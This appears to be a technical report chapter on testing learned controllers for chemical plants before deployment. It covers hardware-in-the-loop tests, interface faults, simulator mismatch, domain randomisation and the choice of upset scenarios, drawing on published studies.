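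A team can therefore use 20 simple relations to check alarms, screens and switching. But it should not train a controller on them, or rely on them to judge how well a controller controls the temperature.

### How much time and trouble the tests save

The best-known experiment on the benefits comes from *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* ("The benefits of virtual commissioning"; Zäh, Wünsch and colleagues, 2006). Wünsch's thesis reports that 30 developers with virtual commissioning and 30 without it programmed the same can press, a small machine with 10 actuators and 17 sensors. When work on the real machine began, the software developed with virtual commissioning met 84% of the requirements on average (85% according to Worm and colleagues), against 37% for the software developed without it. The group with virtual commissioning then spent about 75% less time on commissioning and 15% less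 on the whole job.

The difference in quality is large, but each session lasted only about two and a half hours. The developers also received a finished model, so the savings exclude the effort of building one, which is the barrier practitioners mention most often. A can press runs mainly on switches and sequences, so the experiment provides no evidence about continuous temperature control.

In a larger project in Wünsch's thesis, engineers connected the real controller of a brickworks, with about 1,000 inputs and outputs, to a simulation of more than 10,000 bricks moving through the plant. They found swapped switches, wrong addresses and motors that received no setpoint. Modelling took about 80 person-days and testing another 50, and the project saved about two weeks on site. Wünsch concluded that the modelling effort had to fall before such a project would pay for itself.

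The technician who started up the brickworks could make 85% of the remaining software changes by reviewing the code. Another 13% depended on the material in the plant, so nobody could have made them earlier. A trained policy can't be reviewed this way, but an experienced engineer should review the ordinary code around it, which converts units and handles lost signals, before the HIL tests.

Suppliers report impressive savings, but with less detail. Andritz's *IDEAS Checkout* advertises that testing against a simulation can correct up to 82% of control logic errors before installation, citing unnamed studies. AVEVA describes a power plant in Utah that tested its new DCS software on virtual controllers before a four-week shutdown. The controls were in automatic within 24 hours of startup, and a lost day costs the plant over $1 million. AVEVA does not compare this with a startup without the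 simulator, and the plant's simulator instructor said that the startup was not "flawless" and that the controls caused more of the problems than the operators did.

Worm and colleagues also cite the Hammerfest liquefied natural gas plant in Norway, where virtual commissioning found more than 500 items to resolve. This count doesn't indicate how many faults remained.

### Independent tests for ships and drilling rigs

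In shipping and offshore drilling, owners can hire an outside company to do the HIL tests. DNV's *HIL testing* describes over 20 years of such work on systems including cranes, blowout preventers and dynamic positioning, which uses a ship's thrusters to hold it in place. DNV connects the control system to a simulator and tests the control system as a black box, so the manufacturer does not have to disclose its code. The testers need a description of what the system should do, detailed knowledge of its signals, and understanding of the equipment it controls. DNV lists fewer software problems and better control of the schedule among the benefits, but gives no error counts.

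This approach suits learned controllers because a tester would learn little from seeing the policy's parameters. An independent tester also has less reason than the developer to avoid awkward cases. But black-box testing works only if the testers can trigger each function from the inputs and see its effect at the outputs, as Skjetne and Egeland point out. On the column, the limiter could hide the fact that a policy keeps commanding full steam, since the valve would never open beyond 70%. The supplier should therefore let testers see the raw command as well as the limited one.

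DNV has also moved some tests away from hardware. Its *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes running a fishing vessel's control system in the cloud, where many copies can each run a different simulated voyage at the same time. This removes the limit on the number of cases, but testing the real network cards and cables still requires a bench.

### Interface faults to test

Skjetne and Egeland list many ways in which a signal can fail, including wrong scaling, drift, freezing and incorrect status flags. A learned controller adds more, because it usually runs on a separate computer and may take a varying amount of time to compute each action. The tests below assume that the controller acts once a minute, and their limits are examples.

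| Fault | How to create it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong units or scaling | Change a transmitter's range in the simulator but not in the DCS | A comparison with neighbouring trays raises an alarm, and the learned controller hands over |
| Stale reading | Freeze a temperature and leave its flag on "good" | An alarm within two minutes, and the DCS holds the valve |
| Missing reading | Disconnect the signal | The controller never treats the gap as zero, and it hands over after two missed samples |
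| Clock drift | Set the controller's clock back by 60 seconds | An alarm as soon as the clocks differ by more than 5 seconds |
| Slow inference | Delay the controller's answer by 90 seconds | The DCS discards the late answer and the fallback takes over |
| Lost connection | Unplug the network cable, then reconnect it | The fallback takes over within 5 seconds, and the learned controller waits for an operator before it resumes |
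| Restart | Cut the power to the controller's computer during a move | It comes back in standby with the correct policy file and sends no command |
| Switch to the fallback | Switch the learned controller off while the valve is moving | The switch itself moves the valve by no more than 1 point |

A scaling fault can produce a believable but wrong reading. If the transmitter covers 0 to 200 °C but the DCS assumes 0 to 150 °C, a tray at 110 °C appears to be at 82.5 °C, and the controller will add steam to a column that is already hot enough. Software that replaces missing readings with zero creates a similar danger, because the column then appears to be at 0 °C. Ali and colleagues found that filling short gaps with a median value instead of zero was one of several data-handling choices that materially changed their results.

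Clock drift makes the check for stale data unreliable. A clock that loses 2 seconds a day is 60 seconds behind after a month. A rule that rejects readings more than 90 seconds old will then accept readings that are 150 seconds old, because they appear 60 seconds newer than they are.

Slow inference is unlikely to matter in the hotel system, where a decision for 95 units takes less than 0.2 seconds of a five-minute cycle. Restarts need more care. Ali and colleagues save each unit's state every cycle so that a sudden stop neither loses nor duplicates a record. Their software also does not start if the saved network does not match the program, because it could otherwise run an untrained network, which would send out noise while appearing to work normally.

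The switch to the fallback should be bumpless, meaning that the valve does not jump. While the learned controller has the valve at position u, the DCS should keep setting the PID loop's integral term to u − Kp·e (ignoring the derivative term), so that the loop would output the same position if it took over. If the valve is at 58%, the temperature is 0.5 °C too low and Kp is 2 points per °C, the integral term should be 57. If it is still 44 from the last time the loop was in use, the loop will output 45% and the valve will jump by 13 points.

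The tests should also compare the controller's reported status with its commands. In the hotel system, 78 of 104 air-conditioning units reported that the learned controller was active although it was issuing no command. Ali and colleagues caught the mismatch in tests before operation. In closed-loop mode, staff could have left a valve alone because they believed the learned controller was adjusting it. It would be worse if the controller were reported as inactive while it was issuing commands, because a technician could start work on a valve that was about to move. An HIL test can find both mismatches by comparing the status on the operator's screen with the signal that reaches the simulated valve, in every mode and after every restart.

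## Testing the controller when the simulator is wrong

Even a simulator that has passed every check against plant data will respond somewhat differently from the plant to the same inputs. This difference is called model-plant mismatch. HIL tests do not remove it, because the column behind the real control computers is still simulated. A team therefore needs to know how much mismatch the controller can tolerate and whether the plant is likely to produce more than that. The team can find out by deliberately introducing errors into the simulator.

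### Where the mismatch comes from

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that includes controllers for particle accelerators, distinguishes two reasons a simulator can be wrong. The simulator has errors from the start, and the real machine then drifts while the simulator stays the same.

A simulator of a distillation column can differ from the real column in several ways. It may have the wrong gain, which is the change in temperature for each point of valve opening, or the wrong dead time, which is the delay before the temperature responds. Dead time also varies with the feed rate because liquid moves through the pipes more slowly at low flow. Fouling, the buildup of deposits on the reboiler tubes, weakens the effect of steam until somebody cleans them. A sticking valve doesn't move in response to small commands and then jumps, so the temperature cycles around its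 setpoint. Sensor noise causes a controller that reacts strongly to move the valve when nothing has changed. If a tanker delivers feed with less of the lighter component, the column needs a different amount of steam, but no sensor shows why.

*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) simulated an unmeasured change in the feed to a reactor. The purely learned controller settled on a compromise that tracked the setpoint poorly both before and after the change. A second version with a PID controller built into the policy stayed close to the setpoint, because PID feedback responds to the error whatever its cause.

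Mismatch is also a problem for conventional advanced control. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) points out that engineers may have to redesign an MPC controller when a transport delay changes, because settings such as how far ahead it predicts depend on that delay.

### How wrong the gain can be

Suppose a controller reads the temperature error e once per step and tries to remove a fraction a of it. It moves the valve by a·e/K_model, where K_model is the gain in the simulator. The real column has the gain K_true, so the error at the next step is

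e(next) = e·(1 − a·K_true/K_model)

The error shrinks to zero if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. With a = 0.8 and a perfect model, the factor is 0.2, and an error of 1 °C shrinks to 0.2 °C and then 0.04 °C. If the real gain is 1.5 times the simulated one, the factor is −0.2, and the temperature overshoots slightly but still settles. With a = 0.8, the temperature settles only if the real gain is less than 2.5 times the simulated one. If it is three times the simulated one, the factor is −1.4, and the error grows from 1 °C to −1.4, 1.96 and −2.74 °C.

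This calculation assumes that each move takes full effect before the next one. With one extra step of dead time, the controller is always responding to an error that its previous move has not yet changed:

e(k+1) = e(k) − a·(K_true/K_model)·e(k−1)

The error now settles only if a·K_true/K_model is below 1, which lowers the limit on K_true/K_model from 2.5 to 1.25. A ratio of 1.5, which was harmless before, now produces errors of 1, 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52 and 1.91 °C, and the swings keep growing.

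A controller can allow for dead time by subtracting the expected effect of moves that have not yet shown up in the temperature. This restores most of the margin, as long as the controller has the right dead time.

| Extra steps of dead time | Largest gain ratio if the controller ignores the dead time | Largest gain ratio if it allows for the right dead time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
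| 2 | 0.77 | 2.13 |

A controller that ignores two extra steps is unstable even with a perfect gain, because its limit of 0.77 is less than 1. A controller that allows for one extra step when the column takes two is also unstable, because its limit is 0.5. An error in the dead time can therefore do more harm than a large error in the gain. For a controller that ignores dead time, halving a doubles every limit but slows control.

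A learned controller has no setting labelled *a*, but an engineer can estimate its value by changing the temperature input by 1 °C and recording how far the valve command moves. If it moves 3.2 points and the simulator's gain is 0.25 °C per point, *a* is 0.8. The estimate may differ for large errors and at other feed rates, so this is a quick check before the full simulations.

### Making the simulator wrong on purpose

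The test team first decides how far to vary each quantity, using plant data. The values below are illustrative.

| Quantity | Value in the simulator | Test range | Evidence for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam valve gain | 0.25 °C per point | 0.18–0.45 | Step tests at three feed rates |
| Dead time | 3 minutes | 2–5 minutes | The same step tests |
| Reboiler heat transfer | 100% of the clean value | 70–100% | Steam use between cleanings |
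| Valve movement lost to sticking | 0 points | 0–2 points | Valve commands compared with position feedback |
| Temperature noise (standard deviation) | 0 °C | 0.05–0.2 °C | Readings during steady running |
| Lighter component in the feed | 50% | 35–65% | Two years of laboratory results |

Quantities such as feed composition often have no sensor. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, estimated the feed purity of a real methanol column and how readily the tower lost heat to the surrounding air. Every five minutes, a learned agent adjusted both values in the simulator to match the simulated temperatures and flows to the plant's. The evaluation used one day of plant data. After a poor start, the agent's purity estimates were generally within 2% of the laboratory samples. A team could run such an estimator over a year of records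 to see how much each quantity varies.

The method cannot separate errors that have the same effect. Kubosawa and colleagues note that a steam meter reading too high and a column losing too much heat can produce the same heat balance, so the data do not show which is wrong. The test should then include several combinations of errors that fit the records equally well, because their effects may differ when it rains.

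The tests can then follow this order:

1. Run the controller on the unmodified simulator for reference.
2. Move each quantity to the low and high ends of its range while the others stay at their normal values. Six quantities need at most 12 runs per scenario.
3. Run all 64 combinations of the ends, plus random combinations from inside the ranges. If one run covers eight hours and the simulator is 50 times faster than the plant, the 64 runs take about ten hours on one computer.
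4. Repeat the worst cases with measurement noise and with the signal delays from the HIL bench.
5. Widen the ranges until the controller fails, and record where that happens.
6. Put the incumbent controller through the same runs.

The tests need to change quantities together as well as one at a time. In the gain example, the controller that ignores dead time tolerates either a gain ratio of 1.5 or one extra step of dead time, but not both together. The worst case may also lie between the ends of the ranges, which is a reason to add an automated search later.

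The results should include the worst case as well as the average. Suppose the limit on IAE after a setpoint change is 20 °C·min. If 63 of the 64 combinations score 16 and the other scores 120, the average is 17.6, which is within the limit despite the one failure. The report should also identify the combination that failed, so that a process engineer can judge whether it could occur.

A team with limited computing time can concentrate on the model parameters that matter most, but which ones matter most depends on the controller. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a motor-driven cart, one on a detailed model and the other on a simplified one. For each policy, they ranked 12 model parameters by their influence on the controlled system. Pendulum length ranked first with one policy and sixth with the other. A ranking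 made for one version of a controller may therefore be out of date after retraining.

### Running the controller on a second simulator

Varying a simulator's parameters can't reveal an effect that its equations leave out. A second simulator might include that effect if other people built it with different software and, ideally, different data.

Xu and Tran's experiment shows why this test is useful and how easily a team could misread it. Their simplified model left out friction, among other things. The policy trained on it balanced the pendulum in both that model and the detailed one, with similar movements. On the real cart, it failed in three of five runs, and the cart shook constantly in the other two. The policy trained on the detailed model balanced the real pendulum and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees.

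The weaker policy had shown a problem in the second, detailed simulator, where its cart strayed slightly beyond the permitted 0.2 metres from the centre. The policy would have passed a test that checked only whether the pendulum stayed up, but failed one that treated the track limit as a hard criterion. The two policies differed more when tested in the same simulator from many starting positions and speeds. The weaker one succeeded from about 20% of the 80,979 starting conditions and the better one from 57%. These percentages depend on how Xu and Tran chose the starting conditions, but they used the same ones for both policies.

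The researchers suspect that leaving the cart's friction out of the simplified model was a main cause of the failures. A more direct test would be to restore only that friction, retrain the policy and run it in the laboratory again.

A second simulator can also introduce realistic timing. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) describes learned policies for positioning the hammer on a small excavator. Before the hardware trials, the researchers ran the policies on a second simulator, connected through the software that would control the real machine. The policies succeeded less often there when the task demanded high precision. The researchers attribute this partly to delays that are present in the real machine but were missing from the training simulator.

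### Training over randomised parameters

Developers often try to make a policy tolerant of mismatch by varying the simulator during training, a method called domain randomisation. At the start of each trial, the program draws new values for quantities such as the gain, dead time and feed composition. The policy does not receive these values, so it has to learn moves that work reasonably well across all of them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) extends the idea to communication faults by also randomising delays and message losses.

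Training minimises the average cost of a trial over the range of drawn values, so a rare combination that ends badly may have little influence on the policy. The survey also covers methods that train against the worst case instead.

Wide ranges also have a drawback. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that randomisation tends to make controllers conservative, and the gain example shows why. If the gain ratio can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.25, the best single choice of a is 0.98, and each step removes at least 78% of the error. If the ratio can be anywhere from 0.5 to 3, the best choice is 0.57, and a step may remove only 29%. To counter this, the powertrain study keeps a conventional controller designed on the nominal model and lets the policy add a correction to it, so the policy does not have to learn the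 whole task.

Randomisation doesn't always help. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) compares three policies for a simulated cart and pole, with 100 runs each under severe disturbance. The policy trained without randomisation succeeded in 83 runs, and the one trained with gradually widening randomisation ranges succeeded in 88. That difference could easily be chance. The third policy, trained with randomisation but without the gradual widening, had the best average reward but is listed with no successes. The zero may be a misprint, because the same table gives an average time to success for that policy. If the zero is correct, choosing by average reward would have meant choosing the only policy that never succeeded.

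Tests often use the same ranges as the training. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the researchers varied the mass of simulated machines by up to 40% in training and reported that sensitivity to mass disappeared in tests when the mass was off by 30%. This confirms that the training worked, but it gives no information about a mass that is off by 50% or a kind of error absent from the training. The study also put a safety filter between the policy and the machine. One policy trained without randomisation stayed stable at 70% of the normal mass, but the filter activated at a rate of about 14%. A test report should include how often such a filter activates, so that its successes are not credited to the policy.

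For the column, a team could train the controller on gain ratios from 0.7 to 1.5 and test it on ratios up to 2.5. It could also leave one type of fault, such as the sticking valve, out of training. Someone other than the developers should choose the test ranges, because the developers may repeat the same wrong assumption about the plant in both training and testing.

A simulator can vary the strength of a disturbance widely and still rarely produce a short one. In *Controlling the Production Load of a Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant*, Hashimoto, Onishi and colleagues trained a policy on a simulated chemical plant with random rain, whose cooling strength they drew from a range of 1 to 50 watts per square metre per degree. When rain began, the policy raised the steam flow to a reboiler, as the simulator's manual recommends. But the rain had a 96% chance of continuing at each step. If the weather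 could change once per 30-minute action, an average shower lasted 12.5 hours and only about 8% ended within an hour, so short downpours would have been rare in training. Hashimoto and colleagues say that a practical controller must also stay safe in disturbances it has never encountered, and that this could be much harder.

*A novel sim2real reinforcement learning algorithm for process control* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a "state adaptor" intended to reduce the mismatch itself by making simulated states resemble real ones. It lowered the mean square error by 1.96% on average and improved a second measure, R, by 21.64%. These results come from a simulated roasting process, so they are not yet evidence of transfer to a plant.

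### Artificial rain on a methanol column

NEC-AIST, a joint laboratory of the electronics company NEC and a Japanese national research institute, has tested its controllers on a real column. The column separates methanol from water at a Mitsui Chemicals operator training centre. The researchers imitated heavy rain, which cools the column, by spraying water from the top for 40 minutes.

*Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using Neural ODE Replicas of Dynamic Simulators* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka) compares two controllers for this disturbance. Both changed the steam and reflux setpoints every five minutes to hold six temperatures. The first, which ran on the real column, was an MPC that looked 60 minutes ahead using a neural network trained to copy the plant's simulator. The second was a reinforcement-learning policy, which ran only on the simulator because time on the plant was limited.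 To simulate the rain, the researchers estimated the real column's changing heat loss from the MPC run's data and applied it to the simulated column.

Both controllers eventually restored the temperatures. The MPC mainly raised the steam, and the methanol in the bottom product went slightly above its limit. The learned policy mainly cut the reflux. It kept the top product within specification but responded slowly, and the bottom product was out of range for a long time.

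Kubosawa and colleagues conclude that the MPC is better suited to such disturbances. Their comparison can't show this, because the controllers ran on different plants. The simulated rain contains the errors of the estimator, which treats any unexplained cooling as heat loss. They report one run of each controller, and the preference for steam or reflux may come from how they weighted the goals. Running the MPC on the simulator with the same rain would have given a fairer comparison with little extra work.

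The researchers attribute the policy's slowness to the gap between simulation and reality. But the policy trained and ran on a simulator, so the only part of that explanation that can apply is that the reconstructed rain differed from the disturbances in training. The real column would have added other mismatches. The result is a good reason not to put this policy on the plant, but weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The MPC run is more useful because it shows that a model copied from a training simulator was good enough to control a real column through one disturbance. It does not show an improvement over the existing PID loops, because the researchers report no run with those loops, though they considered them unlikely to cope.

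In their 2022 paper, Kubosawa and colleagues summarise an earlier study of transfer from simulator to plant that used learned agents on this same column. One agent estimated the column's state, a second used the simulator to plan a change in product purity, and a third corrected the plan whenever the plant departed from the prediction. Although sprayed water cooled the column during the change, the researchers report that the operation went adequately as planned. The third agent matters most here because it responds to the difference between simulator and plant without requiring information about the cause.

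The partners have since moved to a larger plant. Mitsui Chemicals' joint announcement *大規模ボイラープラントで AI による運転支援に成功* ("AI successfully supports operation of a large boiler plant", 2024) says that the system guided a boiler startup in Osaka and matched skilled operators in raising the pressure. The system guided people, so the startup did not test a controller acting alone.

### The same controller in simulation and on hardware

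Matched trials on a simulator and a real machine measure the effect of mismatch most directly. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) reports 210 simulated trials and 210 matching field trials of a small vessel that collects floating waste. The trials covered 14 conditions, with one set in simulation and one in the field for each condition. The controller reached every goal in 23 of the 28 sets. All the failures came in conditions that strongly disturbed its commands to the actuators, and most occurred where the actuators behaved differently from the model used in training. This is a reason to give the column's steam valve at least as much attention as its chemistry.

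Even when the model is good, a policy trained only on it can perform worse than one trained on the real equipment. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compares a policy trained on the real actuator with one trained only on a model of it. The model-trained policy had 13 to 17% more error on three of the four test signals and did slightly better on the slowest. Plant operators can rarely let a policy learn by trial and error on a real column, so they have to accept this kind of added error or correct for it later.

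*State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U*, whose simulated noise and delay tests came up earlier, also reports a test on the real fusion device. The policy controlled the plasma's current and horizontal position for 650 milliseconds without further training, but its errors were several times larger than the simulation had suggested. In simulation without noise, it had kept the position within 5 millimetres of the target and the current within 2 kiloamperes. On the device, the position was off by 5 millimetres on average and 17 at most, and the current by about 6 kiloamperes on average and 32 at most.

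The researchers also compared this run with one under the existing PID controller. The learned policy held the position better but the current less steadily. The text gives the reduction in the position's mean square error as 41%, but the table implies 83%. The table is probably right, because its figures roughly agree with the average errors and standard deviations listed beside them. One run of each controller cannot show how large the advantage usually is. Throughout, a fast PID loop also kept control of the vertical position, which the training model had reproduced poorly.

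The policy could not fully sustain a second type of plasma, whose shape matters more. The training model treats the plasma as a rigid object and has no parameter for its shape, so varying all of the model's parameters over any range would not have revealed this failure.

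## Choosing the rare upsets to test

Varying a simulator's gains and delays shows how the controller performs on a column that runs normally but differs from the model. The team also has to test the controller during upsets, such as a pump trip or a loss of cooling water, when both the plant's records and the simulator are least reliable. Nobody can test every upset, so the team needs a way to choose which ones to test.

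### Why records and simulators contain few upsets

Engineers design plants to run steadily, so plant records mostly cover normal operation, and the few abnormal events they include are often incompletely documented (Werner, Arweiler and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset*). Deliberately causing more abnormal events is generally unacceptable for safety, regulatory and economic reasons.

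The upsets that do occur usually end early. If the pressure in the example column climbs towards its 1.8 bar limit, an operator or the interlock cuts the steam, so the record contains no data on how the column behaves at 1.9 bar.

Simulators have a similar gap because engineers tune them on the same records and on small step tests. An upset can also involve physics that the simulator doesn't model. When a column floods, separation collapses, but a standard tray model may still calculate a clean separation. When a compressor stops, gas can flow backwards through a pipe that the model treats as one-way. A relief valve may have to pass a boiling mixture of liquid and vapour, and formulas for liquid or gas alone give the wrong flow for that mixture.

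A model fitted to normal operation can fail to predict a runaway reaction. Suppose a cooling jacket at 70 °C removes 1 kW of heat from a reactor for each degree of temperature difference. The reaction produces 10 kW at 80 °C, which the jacket exactly balances, and its heat output doubles with every 10 °C rise. At 85 °C the reaction produces 14 kW and the jacket removes 15 kW, so the reactor cools back down. But at 100 °C the reaction produces 40 kW and the jacket removes only 30 kW, so the temperature keeps rising. A straight-line model fitted near 80 °C would predict a heat output of about 24 kW at 100 °C, and so would wrongly predict that the reactor recovers.

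### Simulated and recorded upsets compared

Few published studies compare a simulated upset with a recording of the same event. One of the clearest is *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999). In that outage, a series of line and generator failures split the grid of western North America into four islands and cut off 7.49 million customers. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt simulated the sequence with the utilities' standard model. The simulated power swings between regions died away, but on the real grid they persisted and then grew, and the grid began to break up about 75 seconds after the swings started.

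Many of the model's flaws were in how it represented control equipment. It oversimplified the controls of a long direct-current line and left out the automatic adjustment of power stations and some voltage controls. It also overestimated how quickly large steam turbines would respond, and treated customers' demand too simply. After Kosterev and colleagues corrected all this, the simulated swings grew almost as fast as the recorded ones. But they made the corrections to match this event, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model would predict the next one. A column simulator could similarly get an upset wrong if it copies the column's own control logic exactly but leaves out the controls of the steam network that the column shares with other units.

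Texas City is a closer parallel. In March 2005, operators at BP's refinery overfilled a distillation column during a startup, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. In *Dynamic simulation of Texas City Refinery explosion for safety studies*, Isimite and Rubini simulated the column as a plain tank because no distillation was taking place and the conditions were outside the range of standard tray models. Their simulated level reached 47.9 metres at 13:12, while the accident investigation reported 48 metres at 13:02. The match is close, but it is not a demanding test, because the level in a tank with a closed outlet depends mainly on its inflow and volume, both of which they took from published accounts. They also report that an earlier team failed to reproduce the two-phase flow beyond the relief valves, for which critical data were missing.

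Werner and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, on a small glass column in a university laboratory. They report in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) that this plant can emulate most types of fault seen at industrial scale. They tuned their simulator on one normal run and used it to predict the others. It reproduced the flows well after a sudden change in heating, but underestimated the response to a change in reflux. Of the three faults they discuss in detail, a pressure change led to the largest errors, mainly because the simulator did not include the pressure controller.

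The simulator could represent only 36 of the 71 confirmed faults. Werner and colleagues could not simulate foaming, sensor noise or sensor drift, and they left out startup and shutdown. Their model also assumes that every stage always holds both liquid and vapour, so it cannot represent a tray that runs dry. The good results therefore apply mostly to faults that amount to a changed setting, which are the easiest to simulate.

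### What a clean run rules out

A long trial without an incident may not replace these tests, because it only puts an upper bound on the rate of harmful events. If these events happen independently at a constant average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a time T is e^(−λT). This chance is 5% when λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T. At any higher rate, the trial would have had more than a 95% chance of including at least one event, so 3/T is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

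| Time without an event | Rates it rules out |
|---|---|
| 35 days | Above about one event in 12 days |
| 1 year | Above 3 a year |
| 4 years | Above 0.75 a year, or one in 16 months |
| 30 years | Above one in 10 years |

The 30 days under AI control that ENEOS required would rule out only rates above one event in 10 days.

Even these bounds assume a constant event rate, which does not hold if equipment wears or if the trial misses the winter. They also assume that someone notices every event and that the controller stays the same, so T must be counted from zero after retraining. T includes only the time when the controller was in service. If operators switch it off at the first sign of trouble, a trial can record no events because the controller never faced an upset.

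The number of upsets in a trial matters more than the trial's length. If the reflux pump trips once every two years on average, a four-year trial will include about two trips. A controller that handled both could still have a 78% chance of failing the next one, because a controller with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of handling two trips in a row.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

Many researchers test control and fault-detection methods on a simulated chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman process. *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) presented it as a challenge with 12 valves and 41 measurements. According to *SensorSCAN* (2022), it has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which removes unwanted light components from the product. The reactions give off heat, and the plant is unstable without control.

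The standard list contains 20 disturbances. Seven are sudden changes in a process variable, five are increases in random variation, one is a slow drift in the reaction rate, and two are sticking valves. Downs and Vogel left the other five unidentified.

The disturbances vary greatly in difficulty. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) reports that the ordinary cooling loop compensates for disturbance 4, a change in cooling-water temperature, by moving its valve. Disturbance 6, the loss of one of the feeds, is among the hardest. In *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017), the plant shut down under a conventional control scheme after 17 hours and 43 minutes because the liquid level in the stripper fell too low.

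An average over many upsets can hide complete failure in some of them. Jang and colleagues used 21 disturbances, with added noise and valve sticking, to test learned controllers on this process. Their deployment contract limits failures to 5% and gives normal conditions a weight of 70% and stress conditions 30%. If the 30% were spread evenly over the 21 disturbances, each would count for 1.4%. A controller could then fail every time in three of them and still meet the limit, with an overall failure rate of 4.3%. A separate pass condition for each rare upset is safer.

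The benchmark also omits much of what a plant needs to test. None of its 15 identified disturbances is a startup, a shutdown, a failed sensor or a pump trip. *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) uses an extended dataset that adds changes of operating mode and faults of different sizes, but only one fault at a time. Vyas and Mercangöz note in *OperAItor* (2026) that such benchmarks do not necessarily include standby equipment, limits on what an operator may do, alarm handling or independent interlocks. A good score on Tennessee Eastman is therefore a reason to try a method, but it is little evidence of how a controller for another plant will handle a pump trip.

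### plantbench and the limits of small-signal analysis

Territo, Briceno-Mena and Romagnoli (2026), in *A Plantwide Simulation Library for Control-Oriented Design*, present plantbench, a library in which a settings file defines each simulated plant so that other groups can repeat a run. Their example is a reactor followed by a 30-stage column that returns unreacted material to it. They applied six upsets:

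- a 10% increase in production
- a 20% increase in production
- a 10% decrease in production
- a 50% increase in the inert content of the feed
- a feed 10 °C colder
- a change in the composition setpoint

With seven versions of the plant and 48 combinations of controller tuning and analyser delay, this made 2,016 runs. All the controllers were conventional, so the results are about the upsets, not learned control.

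The plant settled in 78.4% of the runs. In 82 runs (4.1%) it ended in a sustained oscillation, and 50 of those followed the 20% production increase. Engineers often try to predict such oscillations from the damping ratio, which measures how quickly small swings die out near the normal operating point. Territo and colleagues had to accept 173 false alarms to find 60 of the 82 oscillating runs this way. A classifier that used data from the first 100 minutes after each upset found the same number with 5 false alarms.

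The classifier used data from the start of each upset, so the comparison mainly shows that running the upset at all is useful. In the clearest oscillating case, the cooling valve was at a limit for 75% of the run, and an analysis of small movements does not include such limits. A learned controller that is stable near normal operation could have the same problem.

The length of a test also matters. The other 17.5% of runs had neither settled nor reached a sustained oscillation after 25 simulated hours. Almost all of these involved the extra inert material, whose effects on the plant take longer than that to develop. Territo and colleagues call their results "model-to-model" because the simulator also determined the outcomes. They did not compare the results with a real plant.

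### OperAItor and the time available to act

Vyas and Mercangöz built a simulator that is closer to the example column. OperAItor has a reactor that feeds a ten-tray distillation column, with eight control loops, 22 alarms, 11 interlocks and a standby for each of five pumps. They combined ten faults into 20 scenarios, of which ten had one fault, seven had two and three had three. With no intervention, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. The time from a single persistent fault to the stop varied widely:

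| Fault | Minutes from fault to plant stop |
|---|---|
| Reflux pump trips | 7 |
| Distillate (top product) pump trips | 12 |
| Condenser loses most of its cooling | 13 |
| Reflux drum leaks | 36 |
| Bottoms pump trips | 39 |
| Feed pump trips | 71 |
| Hydrogen vent loses capacity | 168 |
| Reactor pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar low | 188 |

The controllers were language models that could change setpoints, reduce the feed or start standby pumps. The study tested four models with five ways of checking a proposed action, one of which checked only whether the software could carry it out. In the main comparison, three of the models had 7 stops without additional checks and 5 to 8 with them, so the checks made little difference. The smallest model had 13 stops without additional checks, 15 when it reviewed its own proposals, and 7 when fixed rules checked its evidence, authority and procedures.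 Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance.

Some actions made matters worse. When the reflux drum was leaking, one model lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 13 minutes instead of 36. A scenario test should therefore include a run without the controller's intervention, to show whether the controller made the plant stop sooner.

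In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single action that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated kept the plant within its limits, so the right response was to escalate. Vyas and Mercangöz did not rule out that a combination of actions could have worked.

These results apply only to the simulator, which does not model flooding. One of the checks used a perfect copy of the plant to predict each action's effects. The simulated clock also stopped while the language models ran. The slowest combination averaged 405 seconds per decision, almost as long as the seven minutes between a reflux pump trip and the plant stop. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm that fault. On a running plant with the same hardware, the decision would probably have come too late.

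### Where to find scenarios

Most plants already have a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guidewords such as "no flow" or "more temperature" to each part of the design and lists the causes, consequences and safeguards of each deviation. The simulation team can turn each entry into a scenario. It also needs to add the learned controller to the list of possible causes, because the HAZOP probably predates the controller.

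Isimite and Rubini simulated "more temperature" for the Texas City column by lighting all four furnace burners at 10:00. In the accident, the operators lit two at first and two more at 11:17. The simulated feed vaporised completely at 12:30 instead of 13:10, but the liquid level rose less than in the accident. Because a more severe starting event can make one measurement worse and another better, a team should run each scenario at several sizes, not only the largest.

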